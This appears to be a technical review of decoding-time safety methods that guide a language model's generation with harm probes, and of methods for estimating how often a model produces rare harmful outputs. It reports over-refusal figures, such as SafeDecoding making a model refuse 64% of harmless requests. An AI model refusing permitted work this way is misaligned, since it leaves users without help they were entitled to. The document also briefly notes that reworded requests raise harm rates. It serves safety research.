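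These safety rates may also be too high, because the same cost model guided the search and graded its results. A search for low-cost responses will also find harmful ones that the cost model wrongly scores as low-cost, and the same model will then grade them as safe. An independent judge would give a better estimate. Ji and colleagues also did not test prompts designed to bypass safety training, leaving them for future work.

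### Choosing tokens with Root Defense Strategies

InferenceGuard compares blocks of 32 tokens, while *Root Defense Strategies* (Zeng, Shang and colleagues, 2025) uses the scores to choose each token. At each step, the method obtains the hidden state that each of the model's most likely next tokens would produce. It projects each state onto a few main directions in which hidden states vary, then scores the result with a linear classifier.

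The next table shows how often five models complied with harmful requests, averaged over three collections, and how often they refused harmless ones, averaged over two.

| Model | Complied with harmful: before | Complied with harmful: after | Refused harmless: before | Refused harmless: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 42.3% | 5.3% | 2.0% | 0% |
| Vicuna-13B | 28.0% | 1.3% | 10.0% | 6.0% |
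| Llama 2 | 9.0% | 0% | 32.5% | 32.5% |
| Qwen2 | 6.0% | 0% | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| Llama 3 | 2.0% | 0% | 6.0% | 6.0% |

Every model complied with harmful requests less often, and none refused harmless requests more often. Other defences often caused more refusals of harmless requests. SafeDecoding, which makes refusal phrases more likely, reduced Vicuna-7B's compliance with harmful requests to 7% but made it refuse 64% of the harmless requests in XSTest.

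Zeng and colleagues detected refusals of harmless requests by searching for stock phrases, so they may have missed refusals that were worded differently. In a separate test of response quality, GPT-4 rated helpfulness on a scale from 1 to 5. The average rating fell modestly, from 4.55 to 4.41 for Vicuna-13B and from 4.59 to 4.24 for Llama 2.

The classifier's score does not measure future risk, even though the paper calls it a harmfulness score. Zeng and colleagues trained the classifier only on requests, 100 harmful and 100 harmless. On responses to harmful requests, it scored refusals as more harmful than compliant answers, probably because the hidden state at the start of a refusal still carries a strong signal that the request was harmful.

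The paper's description of the method reflects this confusion. The text describes a preference for less harmful tokens, but the formula selects the token with the highest harm score. The formula fits the reported results better, because on harmful requests the highest score tends to belong to a refusal. Choosing the lowest score because it is labelled "harm" would steer the model towards compliance. Developers should therefore check a probe's scores against rollout outcomes before using it in a search, including whether a high score means more harm or less.

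The classifier also had trouble with harmless requests that sound alarming. On XSTest, which includes such requests, its AUROC for separating harmful from harmless requests was 0.65 to 0.89, depending on the model, compared with at least 0.99 on three other collections.

Scoring tokens that the model has not yet processed can slow generation. Vicuna-7B normally wrote 42 tokens per second, but only 21 when the full model computed the hidden state of every candidate. Zeng and colleagues then added a small network that predicts these hidden states, and the speed rose to 73. Networks of this kind can also speed up ordinary generation, so the increase doesn't mean that the safety check takes no time. A fair comparison would give the undefended model the same network.

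Like any method that picks from the model's most likely tokens, this one fails when none of them leads to a safe response. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge both this and the opposite failure, in which all the likely tokens begin a refusal of a harmless request. Llama 2 may be an example, since it refused as many harmless requests with the method as without it.

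## What do errors in the scores do to the search?

A search picks the branch with the best score. That branch may be safe, or the probe may have scored it as safer than it is. The more branches the search compares, the more likely it is to find such an error, so even a probe that is right on average will tend to underestimate the harmfulness of the branches the search chooses.

### The best score is partly luck

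Suppose ten branches all have a future risk of 0.30, and the probe's errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.10. A search for safe text picks the branch with the lowest score, which will be about 0.15 on average. That branch is as risky as the others, but its score is only about half its true risk.

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) described this effect in decision analysis. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reproduces that paper's figures. When all the options are equally good, the winner's score is too favourable by 0.85 standard deviations with three options and by 1.54 with ten. The same calculation gives about 2.5 for 100 options and 3.2 for 1,000, so the effect grows more and more slowly as options are added.

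Rescoring the winning branch with the same probe doesn't remove the selection bias, because the same text gets the same score. New rollouts from that branch give an estimate without this bias, as long as they weren't used to choose it.

If the branches really differ, part of the winner's lead is genuine. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) derives the size of the other part for choosing among candidate improvements to a model:

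overstatement = (1 − h) · s · κ.

Here s is the standard deviation of the scores, h is the share of their variance that comes from real differences, and κ is 1.54 for ten candidates. If the true risks and the errors both have a standard deviation of 0.10, then s is 0.14 and h is 0.5. The lowest of ten scores will be about 0.22 below average, and the true risk of that branch will be about 0.11 below average. Choosing that branch still reduces risk, but only by half the difference in scores.

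Errors that all branches share do less damage when the search only ranks branches against each other. If the probe scores every response to a prompt 0.1 too low, the ranking stays the same. But if the search uses a fixed threshold, the shared error can move every branch across it.

### Wider and deeper searches

Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, asked how many candidates a search can usefully compare. They assumed one good candidate among n, with a true quality higher than the others' by a gap Δ, and scoring errors with standard deviation σ. The best score among the bad candidates rises by roughly σ√(2 ln(n − 1)). It catches up with the good candidate's expected score at about

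n = 1 + exp(Δ² / 2σ²).

This gives about 3 candidates for a gap of σ, 8 for 2σ, and 91 for 3σ. Under the same assumptions, those gaps correspond to AUROCs of 0.76, 0.92 and 0.98, so a modest improvement in a probe can allow a much wider search. The formula underestimates the crossing point for small groups. With a gap of 2σ, the exact crossing point is about 28 candidates instead of 8.

Dalal and colleagues' conclusion that a search beyond this limit does worse than no search doesn't follow from their assumptions. If errors are independent and equal in size, as they assume, the good candidate is always more likely to win than in a random draw. A search can do worse than chance only if the scorer systematically favours bad candidates.

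Their experiments used 5,975 reasoning questions and three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. One scorer was perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under a model, and the other was a model trained to score reasoning steps. With perplexity, widening the beam from one to four changed accuracy by +0.1, −5.4 and −3.9 percentage points across the three models. With the trained scorer, it raised accuracy by 3.4, 6.2 and 8.9 points. The gains are about two standard errors each and the declines at most one and a half, so the evidence that a wider search helps with a better scorer is stronger than the evidence that it hurts with a poor one.

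A deeper search gives scoring errors more chances to eliminate every good branch. If a beam search has a 5% chance of losing all its good branches at each step, it still has at least one after ten steps about 60% of the time, and after twenty steps about 36% of the time. Joo and Klabjan (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*, prove that failures compound in this way. A wider beam makes failure at each step less likely, because several bad branches must then outscore every good one, but failure is still possible.

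When a search is solving a mathematics problem, a branch counts as lost when no continuation can reach the right answer. Errors probably compound more slowly in a search for safe text, at least until something harmful appears, because a response that has started badly can often still turn into a refusal.

Joo and Klabjan's remedy is to keep branches that differ from each other, since similar texts tend to share the same scoring error. Suppose a search can keep two of three branches. Two are nearly identical, with safety scores of 0.90 and 0.88, and the third is very different, with a score of 0.80. The method adds the scores of each pair and subtracts a penalty for similarity. With a penalty strength of 0.2, the nearly identical pair gets 1.78 − 0.40 = 1.38 and the pair with 0.90 and 0.80 gets 1.70 − 0.28 = 1.42, so the search keeps the different branch. This improved guided search on mathematical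 problems by 17% to 35% on average, but nobody has yet shown that it helps a search for safe text.

### Value-filtered decoding

Einbinder and colleagues designed a way of choosing tokens that limits the effect of scoring errors. It uses the value V of each possible next token, the probability that the generation will end safely after that token, or 1 minus the future risk.

The rule forbids every token with a value below a threshold c and otherwise stays as close as possible to the model's own probabilities. "Close" refers to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares a new distribution q with the model's distribution π:

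KL(q‖π) = Σ q(y) · ln(q(y) / π(y)).

It is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise. Let Z be the total probability of the allowed tokens, and let π_c be the distribution that divides each allowed token's probability by Z. For every allowed token, π(y) = Z · π_c(y). Substituting this into the formula gives

KL(q‖π) = KL(q‖π_c) + ln(1/Z).

The last term is the same for every q, so the best choice is q = π_c. In other words, the filter drops the forbidden tokens and scales up the probabilities of the rest so that they add to 1.

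The main alternative requires only that the average value of the next token be high enough. The closest distribution that meets this requirement is found by multiplying each token's probability by exp(λV), where V is the token's value, and rescaling. A larger λ shifts more probability to safe tokens, and λ = 0 leaves the probabilities unchanged.

The table applies both rules to three tokens, with c = 0.5 and λ = 2.

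| Token | Model's probability | V | Filter | Exponential rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.600 | 0.9 | 0.667 | 0.731 |
| B | 0.300 | 0.7 | 0.333 | 0.245 |
| C | 0.100 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.025 |
| Average V | 0.760 | | 0.833 | 0.831 |

The two rules make the next token almost equally safe. The filter keeps A twice as likely as B and replaces only the 10% of draws that land on C. The exponential rule also shifts probability from B to A, even though B is fairly safe, so it has to change at least 13% of draws. But the exponential rule is closer to the model in KL divergence, at 0.06 compared with 0.11 for the filter.

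### What a wrong estimate does

Now suppose the probe overestimates the value of token C, which is really 0.1. The averages in the next table use the true values.

| Estimated V of C | Filter: chance of C | Filter: average V | Exponential: chance of C | Exponential: average V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 (correct) | 0% | 0.833 | 2.5% | 0.831 |
| 0.45 | 0% | 0.833 | 4.8% | 0.814 |
| 0.55 | 10% | 0.760 | 5.8% | 0.806 |

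When the estimate for C is 0.45, the error is large, but the filter still rejects C and loses nothing. At 0.55 the estimate crosses the threshold c, and the filter loses all its benefit, while the exponential rule keeps about two thirds. The filter is therefore more robust than the exponential rule only when errors do not move the estimate across c.

Einbinder and colleagues prove a general version of this. If no estimate is off by more than η, errors can change the filter's decision only on tokens whose true values are within η of the threshold. Under the exponential rule, errors can shift up to tanh(λη/2) of the probability. In the example, errors of up to 0.1 cannot affect the filter but could shift up to 10% of the probability under the exponential rule. In simulations with 50 tokens and errors chosen to do damage, the filter's advantage in average value was 0.24 when most tokens were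 far from the threshold and 0.04 when most were near it.

### Controlled Decoding, ARGS and CARDS

Einbinder and colleagues compared the filter with three earlier methods and gave all of them the same probe, so that only the rules differed.

- Controlled Decoding uses the exponential rule. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (2023) describes how to train its scorer on responses sampled from the unguided model.
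- ARGS adds a multiple of the value to each likely token's probability and takes the highest total. If the multiple is 1, the totals for A, B and C are 1.5, 1.0 and 0.2, so it always picks A. Khanov, Burapacheep and Li (2024), in *ARGS*, used a reward model, which rates how good a text is, and raised the average reward by about 20%.
- CARDS draws a candidate and accepts it with probability exp((V − τ)/β), or always if V is above τ. With τ = 0.8 and β = 0.1, it always accepts A, accepts B 37% of the time and almost never accepts C. The target τ rises as the response gets longer.

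The original version of CARDS drew whole segments of text and scored them with a reward model. *Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment* (2024) acknowledges that the reward model's accuracy is a bottleneck. *TreeBoN* (2024) found that when responses longer than 128 tokens were cut to a third of their length, the reward for the partial text had little correlation with the reward for the full response. A probe trained to predict from a prefix how the full response will turn out is better suited to scoring partial text.

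### How often the filter disturbs a safe response

The filter changes a response only when the model draws a token that the filter rejects. Some of these changes are unnecessary because the response would have ended safely anyway. Exact values limit how often this can happen.

If the model responds safely to a prompt with probability p = 0.9, about 900 of 1,000 responses are safe and 100 are harmful. The filter intervenes when the value first falls below c = 0.2. Fewer than 20% of the responses it intervenes on would have ended safely, so it intervenes on at least four harmful responses for every safe one. Since only 100 responses are harmful, it can intervene on at most 25 safe ones, or 2.8% of the 900.

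For many prompts, the limit on the share of safe responses disturbed is

c/(1 − c) × the average of (1 − p)/p over safe responses.

Einbinder and colleagues prove this using the martingale property. In the example, the value is 0.25 × 0.1/0.9, again 2.8%. The average gives more weight to prompts with more safe responses, so it simplifies to the overall share of harmful responses divided by the overall share of safe ones. If 14% of all responses are harmful, a threshold of 0.5 can disturb at most 16% of the safe ones.

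The argument fails when the values are estimates. Suppose the probe gives a value of 0.15 to prefixes that really have a 90% chance of ending safely. Nine in ten of the responses that the filter interrupts at these prefixes would have been safe. The filter can therefore interrupt many safe responses even when few responses are harmful.

Einbinder and colleagues' own probe gave estimates that differed from the observed share of safe responses by 0.13 to 0.20 on average. Part of this error comes from training, where unsafe responses were rare and had a weight of 0.7 in the loss, against 0.3 for safe ones. This weighting alone would turn a true safe share of 0.90 into an estimate of about 0.79.

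### A threshold for estimated values

Conformal calibration chooses the threshold from data, without assuming that the estimates are correct. It starts with safe responses that the model wrote without the filter. For each one, it records the lowest value that the probe gave at any token, which is the highest threshold that would have left the response undisturbed.

Suppose there are 99 such responses and the user accepts a 5% rate of unnecessary intervention. The method sets c to the fifth-lowest of the 99 recorded values. The lowest value of a new safe response is equally likely to hold any rank among the 100 values, so it has at most a 5% chance of falling below c.

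This works for any probe, but a poor one gives some safe responses very low values, which lowers the threshold and weakens the filter. The guarantee depends on using the same kind of prompts and the same model and judge as the calibration set, so it may not hold on unfamiliar prompts.

The guarantee covers only unnecessary interventions, averaged over all prompts. It does not limit how many harmful responses get through, and a filter that never intervenes would satisfy it. The result that filtering never lowers the expected safety of a response still requires exact values.

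### The experiments

Einbinder and colleagues tested the method on Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Google's Gemma 4 E4B, with prompts from three safety datasets: HH-RLHF, BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF. The probe was a three-layer network with about 34 million parameters, so the results do not show how well a linear probe would do. They trained it on 5,000 prompts per dataset, with 16 or 24 responses per prompt. Its AUROC was between 0.94 and 0.96 at every stage of a response.

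The filter first draws one token. If its value is too low, the filter draws 39 more and keeps the first whose value is high enough. If there is none, it takes the one with the highest value. It used this fallback in fewer than 10% of responses, except at the strictest setting on HH-RLHF, where the figure was about 70%.

The table shows the results on HH-RLHF, where 84% of responses were harmless without the filter.

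| Accepted rate of unnecessary intervention | Harmless | Helpful | Response unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 83% | 50% | 83% |
| 25% | 90% | 48% | 64% |
| 45% | 94% | 45% | 44% |
| 65% | 96% | 43% | 31% |
| 85% | 96% | 42% | 13% |

The actual rate of unnecessary intervention closely followed the accepted rate, so the calibration worked. But under the strictest limit on interventions, safety did not measurably improve. Raising the share of harmless responses by ten percentage points required changing 56% of all responses, although only 16% had been harmful. An unnecessary intervention can also make a response worse. In one published example, the model was refusing a request about incendiary weapons when the filter rejected a token, and the new continuation described the weapon.

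The filter's responses were much more similar to the model's original ones than the three rival methods' responses were, and its trade-off between safety and helpfulness was about as good or better. On PKU-SafeRLHF it had no advantage in helpfulness. The rival methods changed every response, but this exaggerates the difference between the rules. Controlled Decoding draws 40 candidates and picks one at random, so it would usually write a different response even with λ = 0, whereas the filter keeps the model's first draw whenever it passes.

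A separate test added random noise to the probe's estimates at every token. The table shows the share of responses that were harmless at each noise level, where the noise level is a multiple of how much the estimates normally vary within a response.

| Dataset (no steering) | Method | No noise | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (84%) | Filter | 93.5% | 93.5% | 93.0% | 92.5% | 94.5% |
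| | Controlled Decoding | 90.5% | 91.5% | 88.0% | 89.0% | 89.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF (76%) | Filter | 93.5% | 92.0% | 91.0% | 85.0% | 87.5% |
| | Controlled Decoding | 79.5% | 83.0% | 82.5% | 82.5% | 79.5% |
| BeaverTails (86%) | Filter | 92.5% | 90.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% | 89.5% |
| | Controlled Decoding | 88.5% | 88.5% | 90.5% | 90.0% | 87.0% |

The filter did better in 14 of the 15 comparisons, which Einbinder and colleagues take as support for their theory. It kept most of its benefit under heavy noise, but it also started ahead on all three datasets. On PKU-SafeRLHF and BeaverTails, the heaviest noise hurt the filter more than it hurt Controlled Decoding. Controlled Decoding had little benefit to lose, because it ran at λ = 0.2, the weakest setting in the study. At that setting, the safest possible token gains at most 22% in relative weight over the most dangerous. The test shows that the filter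 tolerates random noise, but not that it does so better than an equally strong exponential rule would.

All the safety results depend on one judge, Llama 3.1 8B, which labelled the probe's training data and graded the final responses for safety and helpfulness. As with InferenceGuard's cost model, the final grades will miss any kind of harm that the judge missed when labelling the training data. The researchers revised the judge's instructions to improve its agreement with them, then checked 280 examples and agreed with it on 91%.

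### When the search changes what the probe reads

Random noise is a mild test, because real errors can depend on the text, and a search can select the texts that the probe scores wrongly. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 ordinary branches are harmful. The probe correctly flags 990 of them but gives the other 10 the lowest scores, perhaps because they open with a warning and then comply. An ordinary test would find almost no errors. But if a search keeps the 100 branches with the lowest scores, 10% of them are harmful, which is the same rate as without the search.

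*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs an extreme case of this. A model predicts past outcomes almost perfectly, but the option it ranks highest is worth nothing. Testing the model on separate past data would not reveal the problem, because options like the chosen one are too rare in that data. Similarly, a probe can pass a test on ordinary responses and still fail on the ones a search selects.

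*Evolutionary Guided Decoding* reports signs of this problem in summarisation. Three older guidance methods got worse once they pushed the model beyond a KL divergence of 0.4 from its usual output. The paper's own method trains a value function, uses it to guide the model, then retrains it on the guided text. It still achieved a reward of about 3.5 at a divergence of 0.8, while the others stayed below 3.2.

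The best evidence that retraining helps is from a beam search on dialogue, where the second round raised the reward from 2.8 to 3.1, and a third raised it only to 3.15. On summaries, the second round made little difference (4.3 against 4.25). The same kind of model supplied both these rewards and the training labels, so part of the gain may reflect that model's biases.

For a harmfulness probe, the equivalent would be to run the search, sample rollouts from the branches it keeps, label them with a judge, and add them to the training data. If the search will keep filtering, the rollouts should use the same filter.

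Conformal calibration partly avoids the problem. Until the filter first rejects a token, the response is the same kind of text as the calibration set, so the limit on unnecessary interventions still holds. After the first rejection, the model is continuing text it might not have written without the filter, and the calibration no longer shows how reliable the probe's estimates are.

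## Can a search guided by scores measure how often a model produces harm?

A search guided by scores can measure how often a model produces harm if the calculation corrects for the guidance. A search that spends more effort on suspicious branches finds harmful responses more often than ordinary use would, so the calculation must give each of them less weight. With this correction, the estimate is right on average even if the scores are poor, although it may vary widely from run to run. A search that simply drops low-scoring branches tends to underestimate how often harm occurs.

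### What plain sampling costs

Suppose a model responds harmfully to a prompt once in every 10,000 samples on average. The chance of seeing no harm in n samples is 0.9999^n, so it takes about 30,000 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing harm at least once. Estimating the rate with a standard error of 10% of its value takes about a million samples.

Such low rates are common in models that look safe. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five safety-trained models on 313 harmful requests. When Llama 3.1 8B always chose its most likely token, it responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests. When it sampled 10,000 responses to each request, it responded harmfully at least once to 74% of them.

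Research on estimating how often models produce rare outputs starts with *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024), which defined the problem of "low probability estimation". Wu and Hilton studied small models with one to four layers that always chose the most likely next token. The task was to estimate how often a random input would make the model choose a particular token, at rates between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Each method could run the model about 65,000 times, and Wu and Hilton checked the estimates against 4.3 billion random inputs. The best results came from importance sampling, which guides sampling toward inputs likely to produce the token and weights each sample to correct for that guidance.

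### Importance weighting

Importance sampling draws responses from a comparison sampler that produces harm more often than the model does. It then estimates the model's own rate as

(1/n) Σ J(y) · p(y)/q(y),

where J(y) is the judge's verdict on response y (1 or 0, as before), and p(y) and q(y) are the probabilities of y under the model and the sampler.

Suppose the sampler makes every harmful response 2,000 times as likely, which raises the harm rate from 0.01% to 20%. Of 100 samples, about 20 are harmful. Each counts as 1/2,000 of a response, so the estimated harm rate is 20 / 2,000 / 100, or 0.01%.

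The estimate is unbiased, meaning its average over many runs is correct, if the sampler can produce every harmful response that the model can. But it becomes unstable if the sampler rarely produces some of them. Suppose there are two kinds of harmful response, each with a probability of 0.00005 under the model. The sampler produces one kind 20% of the time and the other only 0.001% of the time. In about 99% of runs with 1,000 samples, the second kind never appears and the estimate is near 0.00005, half the true rate. In the other 1%, it appears with a weight of 5 and the estimate is about 0.005, 50 times too high.

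Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, call this problem "under-coverage". It gets worse in longer responses because a response's weight is the product of its tokens' weights. A weight of 1.05 per token grows to about 130 after 100 tokens.

Angell and colleagues used an altered version of each model as the comparison sampler. Their estimates matched those from plain sampling but needed only about 5% as many samples, and they report estimating rates around 1 in 10,000 with 500 samples. Making the sampler more harmful did not always help, because it also moved the sampler further from the original model and made the weights more variable.

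The evidence is weaker for the rarest harms. Angell and colleagues checked their estimates against 10,000 plain samples per request. If the true rate is 1 in 10,000, those samples contain only one harmful response on average. If they contain exactly one, the 95% confidence interval for the rate runs from about 1 in 400,000 to 1 in 1,800. The comparison also left out requests for which plain sampling produced no harmful response.

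Yang and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing events whose probabilities they could establish independently, some as rare as 1 in a billion. They also sampled from an altered version of the model. For one family of events rarer than 1 in 10 million, this was over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling on average, even counting the work of building the sampler. With 128 samples per estimate on GPT-2, a small older model, the margin of error that covered 95% of estimates was still a factor of about 16 on average. That is precise enough to tell 1 in a million from 1 in a billion, but not from 1 in 3 million.

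An accurate estimate for one prompt may not hold for a different wording. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 requests 25 times each, without trying to get past the safeguards. For one request to Llama 3.1 8B, rewording raised the estimated rate of harm from about 1 in 7 million to 1 in 700. Taking the highest of 25 estimates exaggerates such increases, but plain sampling confirmed that many were real. In a test on 100 requests with 100 samples each, 11% of the original wordings and 61% of the worst rewordings produced harm.

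The judge's false alarms matter most when harm is this rare. If the judge wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 safe responses, a true rate of 1 in 10,000 will look like 11 in 10,000.

### Splitting a rare event into stages

Splitting, another way to reach rare events, divides the path to them into stages. If there are four stages and 10% of the branches that reach each one pass it, then 0.1^4, or 1 in 10,000, pass all four. A search could start with 1,000 branches, of which about 100 pass the first stage. It copies these until it has 1,000 again, continues each copy at random, and does the same at each later stage.

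In the ideal case, this gives a standard error of about 19% after generating 4,000 stretches of text. Plain sampling would need about 280,000 complete responses to match it. The gain is smaller in real searches because copies share their earlier text and so are not independent.

The method also requires every harmful response to pass every stage. If a stage requires a probe score of at least 0.3, the search misses all harmful responses that score lower at that point.

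### Weighting branches or dropping them

Suppose a probe gives a high score to 1% of a model's openings and a low score to the rest, and 100 of every million responses are harmful. If the probe is useful, 80 of those 100 come from the high-scoring openings, compared with only 1 if it is useless.

A weighted search with 10,000 continuations samples 5,000 from each group. It multiplies each group's harm rate by that group's share of openings and adds the results. With the useful probe, the high-scoring group produces about 40 harmful responses in 5,000, which contributes 0.01 × 40 / 5,000, or 80 per million. The low-scoring group usually produces none, so the estimate is roughly 80 per million in about nine runs in ten. In most of the remaining runs it produces one, which adds 198 per million. The average estimate over all runs is 100 per million.

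A search that drops branches spends all 10,000 continuations on the high-scoring group and counts the rest as safe.

| Method | Average estimate, per million | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 100 | 100 |
| Weighted, useful probe | 100 | 64 |
| Weighted, useless probe | 100 | 140 |
| Dropping, useful probe | 80 | 9 |
| Dropping, useless probe | 1 | 1 |

A useless probe makes the weighted search less precise, but its estimates are still correct on average. Dropping branches gives estimates that look precise but are too low, and more samples would not correct them. This bias matters less when the aim is only to choose a safer response, as in the pruning methods described earlier.

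### Twisted sequential Monte Carlo

Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, describe a search that corrects for the guidance at every step. It keeps a fixed number of branches, and a learned function ψ, called the "twist", scores each prefix. If the model itself writes the next token, the branch gets the weight

ψ(new prefix) / ψ(old prefix).

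The search then resamples its branches at random in proportion to these weights. It tends to copy branches whose scores rose and drop the others. At the last token, the judge's verdict replaces ψ. The estimated harm rate is the product of the average weights from each step.

This works because the intermediate scores cancel. Suppose a branch starts with a score of 1, then scores 0.002 and 0.01, and finally gets a 1 because the judge calls the finished response harmful. Dividing each score by the previous one gives weights of 0.002, 5 and 100, whose product is 1. Any other positive scores in between would give the same product. If the twist overrates a branch, the search makes more copies of it, but each copy counts for less.

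The estimate is therefore unbiased for any twist that stays above zero wherever harm is still possible. Setting low probe scores to exactly zero would break this condition and amount to dropping those branches.

The best possible twist is the future risk, or any fixed multiple of it. Yang and colleagues point out that this is difficult to learn from ordinary rollouts, because at a harm rate of 1 in 10,000, 10,000 rollouts give only about one harmful example. Zhao and colleagues instead trained the twist partly on weighted samples from the search itself.

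One test of the method used a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, and targeted stories that a classifier scored as more than 99% likely to be toxic. Plain sampling generally found none within the tested budgets. With a learned twist, the search produced nearly equal upper and lower bounds on the logarithm of the rate of such stories. The upper bound requires at least one real example of a toxic story. Without one, users can't compare the two bounds and have only the lower one, which is a lower bound because the logarithm of an unbiased estimate is too low on average.

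### Grouping branches by their hidden states

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of using hidden states to guide a search. The method gives every branch a weight and sorts the branches into groups at regular intervals. It then gives each group about the same number of branches while keeping the group's total weight the same. For example, if 100 branches each have a weight of 0.01, with 98 in one group and 2 in another, each group gets 50 branches. Each branch then has a weight of 0.0196 in the first group and 0.0004 in the second.

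Early in a response, the method groups branches with similar hidden states. Later it groups them by the judge's score for the text so far. The estimate is unbiased for any grouping, so a bad grouping affects only its variance.

Liu and colleagues compared several groupings on the same story model, with 14,336 samples per run. They estimated the true rate at about 12.4 per million from a million plain samples. The last row shows what theory predicts for plain sampling with the same budget.

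| Method | Average estimate, per million | Spread between runs | Runs that found nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden states, then judge | 12.9 | 20.0 | 3% |
| Judge's score only | 18.6 | 47.9 | 6% |
| Random groups | 21.4 | 70.0 | 91% |
| Twisted sequential Monte Carlo | 13.7 | 43.1 | 13% |
| Angell and colleagues' method | 16.7 | 37.2 | 11% |
| Plain sampling | 12.4 | 29 | 84% |

Grouping by hidden states clearly helped, as it had the smallest spread and rarely missed the harm completely. But the spread was still larger than the rate, so a single run could be far off. The gain over plain sampling was modest, equivalent to taking about 2.2 times as many samples. The other guided methods had a larger spread than plain sampling, although a few extreme runs can dominate this measure. Liu and colleagues tried several layers and ways of combining hidden states, so the best result is probably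 partly luck.

On Llama 3.1 8B, the published tests covered more common harms, at rates of 0.25% to 3.8%. With 1,024 samples, the method's estimates came within 14% to 26% of the reference rates. But for the two most common of these harms, estimates from plain sampling with the same budget would have varied about as much or less. So these results don't show that the method saves samples on rare harms in larger models.

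Liu and colleagues' method produces samples that remain usable if the definition of harm changes. When they lowered the toxicity threshold after a run, the method's estimates based on hidden states stayed within about 3% of the reference rate. Reused samples from twisted sequential Monte Carlo gave an estimate 61% too low at the loosest definition, because that search had concentrated on the original target.

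### Splitting in activation space

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, apply splitting to hidden states instead of text. They use Wu and Hilton's benchmark, so the events are again single tokens that follow random inputs.

Their method fits a distribution to the hidden states that ordinary inputs produce. It draws states from this distribution and scores each by how far the target token is ahead of or behind its strongest competitor. At each stage it keeps the highest-scoring states, copies them, and changes the copies slightly without letting their scores fall below that stage's cutoff. The event occurs when the target token takes the lead. Any state where this happens scores above all the earlier cutoffs, so dropping the states below them causes no bias.

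The method avoided many of the zero estimates that Wu and Hilton's importance samplers gave for the rarest tokens. When overestimates and underestimates carried roughly equal penalties, it beat the best earlier method on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with it on the two-layer model. When the penalty for underestimates was much larger, an older method did better because it tended to overestimate.

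Unlike the weighted methods, this one can give biased estimates even with unlimited samples, because it relies on a fitted distribution. It may also reach hidden states that don't correspond to any real text. Parulekar and Liu describe their estimates as diagnostic evidence, not as safety certification.

### Where a probe would fit

None of these studies used a linear probe trained to detect harm.

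| Study | What guided the sampling | Trained harm probe |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and Hilton | Altered input distribution, or a distribution fitted to model outputs | no |
| Angell and colleagues | Altered model | no |
| Yang and colleagues | Altered model | no |
| Zhao and colleagues | Neural network trained as a twist | no |
| Liu and colleagues | Groups of similar hidden states, then the judge's score | no |
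| Parulekar and Liu | Target token's lead, computed from hidden states | no |

A probe could replace the groups in Liu and colleagues' method or serve as the twist. To replace the groups, it would only need to separate branches with different future risks, so its scores would not have to be accurate probabilities. SingProbe's rollout test suggests that a probe can do this when the risks range from 2% to 43%. A probe's ability to separate a risk of 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 100,000 is untested.

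### When a search finds nothing

If 30,000 samples drawn without guidance contain no harm, we can be 95% confident that the rate of harm is below about 1 in 10,000. A guided search that finds no harm doesn't by itself give such a limit. With random groups, Liu and colleagues' method gave an estimate of zero in 91% of runs, even though the true rate was above zero and the estimator was unbiased.

Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing*, ask whether a model can give any harmful response whose likelihood exceeds a set threshold. Finding one such response is enough to answer yes. Answering no requires ruling out every branch that could lead to one, and a search that runs out of time leaves some branches unexamined. If the branches it has fully ruled out account for 60% of the probability, the harm rate could still be as high as 40%.

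Proving that no harmful response has a probability above 1 in 10,000 would not show that harm is rare. A million harmful responses with a probability of 1 in a billion each would all fall below that threshold, but together they would make up 0.1% of the model's output. Almost any single long response is this improbable. If each of 200 tokens has a probability of 0.9, the whole response has a probability of less than 1 in a billion.

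Wu and Hilton give an example where the probability of an output is easy to estimate even though no feasible search will find an input that produces it. Suppose a model outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a 256-bit code that is practically impossible to reverse. Treating the codes as random gives a good estimate of the probability of a chosen code, about 1 in 2^256.

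## Does a score of 0.8 mean an 80% chance of harm?

A score of 0.8 means an 80% chance of harm only if the probe is calibrated for the branches it is scoring, and many probes are not. A probe can rank branches well even when all its scores are far too high. Scores that were calibrated on the training data also become wrong when harm is rarer or more common among the branches being scored than it was in that data, and a search changes how common harm is as it drops branches.

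### Which uses need calibrated scores

Squaring every score turns 0.8 into 0.64 and 0.2 into 0.04. The ranking stays the same, but at most one of the two sets of scores can match the observed frequencies. Einbinder and colleagues gave the rarer class extra weight in training, which also shifts the scores. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) therefore treats the outputs of such probes as scores rather than probabilities.

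A beam search or a best-first queue can use uncalibrated scores because it only ranks the branches of one prompt against each other. The weighted estimates in the previous section don't need calibration either, because the weights cancel any error in the scores.

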